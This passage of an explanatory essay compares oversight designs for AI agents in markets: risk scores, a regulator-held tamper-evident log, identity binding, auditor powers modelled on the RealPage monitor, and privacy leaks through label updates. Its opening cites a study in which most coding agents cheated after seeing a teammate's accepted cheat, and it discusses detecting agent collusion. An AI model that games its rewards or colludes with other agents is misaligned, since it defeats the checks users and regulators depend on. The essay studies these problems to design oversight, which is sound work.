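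Letting agents read everything can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of coding agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) reveals much less. It describes security checks on an agent's code, website, wallet and other features. The agent's wallet holder receives the detailed results, and users can compare agents by a risk score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. Cryptographic proofs show that the checks took place but don't reveal what they found. Cronian and Johnson argue that storing no data removes the risk of a breach, but this also leaves investigators with little to inspect. The score is a simple average, so an agent that scores 0 on four checks and 100 on a fifth still counts as low risk.

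*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design much closer to split access. Agents sign records of their prompts, responses, tool use and results, and send them to a database run by regulators. For every 128 records, the system puts one short code on a shared ledger. Changing any record would change the code, so regulators can't secretly rewrite the log. In a dispute, the system retrieves the relevant records, checks them against the code and applies fixed rules. It then publishes the ruling and any penalty, but not the evidence.

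In tests by Hu and colleagues, the system usually took less than 174 milliseconds to put a full batch's code on the ledger. It also detected several types of attack, including collusion, better than two existing methods. They did not test whether hiding the log from agents makes collusion less likely. They point out that a signature shows who submitted a record but not whether the record is true.

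All these designs depend on a stable identity. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can transfer it, so a new owner may acquire a reputation it did not earn. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an agent's identity to its operator, software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An auditor could then check whether a good label still describes the same agent.

### Objections to split access

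An auditor with the full log has more power than someone who only issues labels. It knows every seller's prices and customers, and could sell that information or use it to run a cartel. The RealPage judgment is one example of how to limit this power. The Justice Department selects a monitor, whom the court must approve. The monitor must keep information confidential and disclose conflicts of interest. It can inspect RealPage's records and code, interview its staff and report to the government, but does not run the company's business. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

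These rules protect the monitor's independence better than they protect the company, which can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance and only within 20 days. Agents whose income depends on their labels would need a broader right of appeal. It would also be safer for one body to assign labels and another to inspect its work, so that no auditor rules on complaints about itself.

Hu and colleagues' method could let agents check part of the auditor's work without seeing one another's records. In a batch of 128 records, Ann needs only seven additional codes to confirm that hers is included. The auditor could not give her valid codes if it had left her record out. But she can't tell from the codes whether the auditor's ruling was fair.

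Appeals may also require evidence about other agents. If Ann loses her good label under stern judging for refusing Bob, the auditor can show her Bob's label at the time without revealing his history. But if she argues that Bob's label was wrong, the auditor has to reopen an earlier case, which may depend on still earlier labels. The auditor could avoid this by judging Ann by the label she saw, even if it later turned out to be mistaken.

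Frequent label updates can reveal some of what the auditor is trying to hide. If Ann's label updates after every sale, ten updates can reveal ten separate verdicts. A rival who knows that Bob was her only customer on Tuesday can tell from the next update how his order went. Published averages can reveal even more, because a reader can calculate the latest rating from the change in the average. If Ann's average falls from 90 after nine ratings to 86 after ten, the tenth rating must have been 50.

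Publishing updates less often would hide individual transactions, but would also protect cheats for longer. If Ann makes 20 sales between updates, she can cheat 20 customers before her label changes. Hu and colleagues publish a reputation change only when it is large and follows a ruling or security alert, mainly to reduce the load on the ledger. This hides routine changes, but anyone who sees an update knows that something serious has happened.

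Split access also can't hide information that sellers can get elsewhere. If Ann posts her price of 8, Dora can see it, and if Ann quotes prices privately, Dora can pose as a customer and ask. Under the RealPage judgment, a rent is public information if the landlord quotes it to anyone who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter. In such markets, hiding prices from rivals would mean hiding them from customers too.
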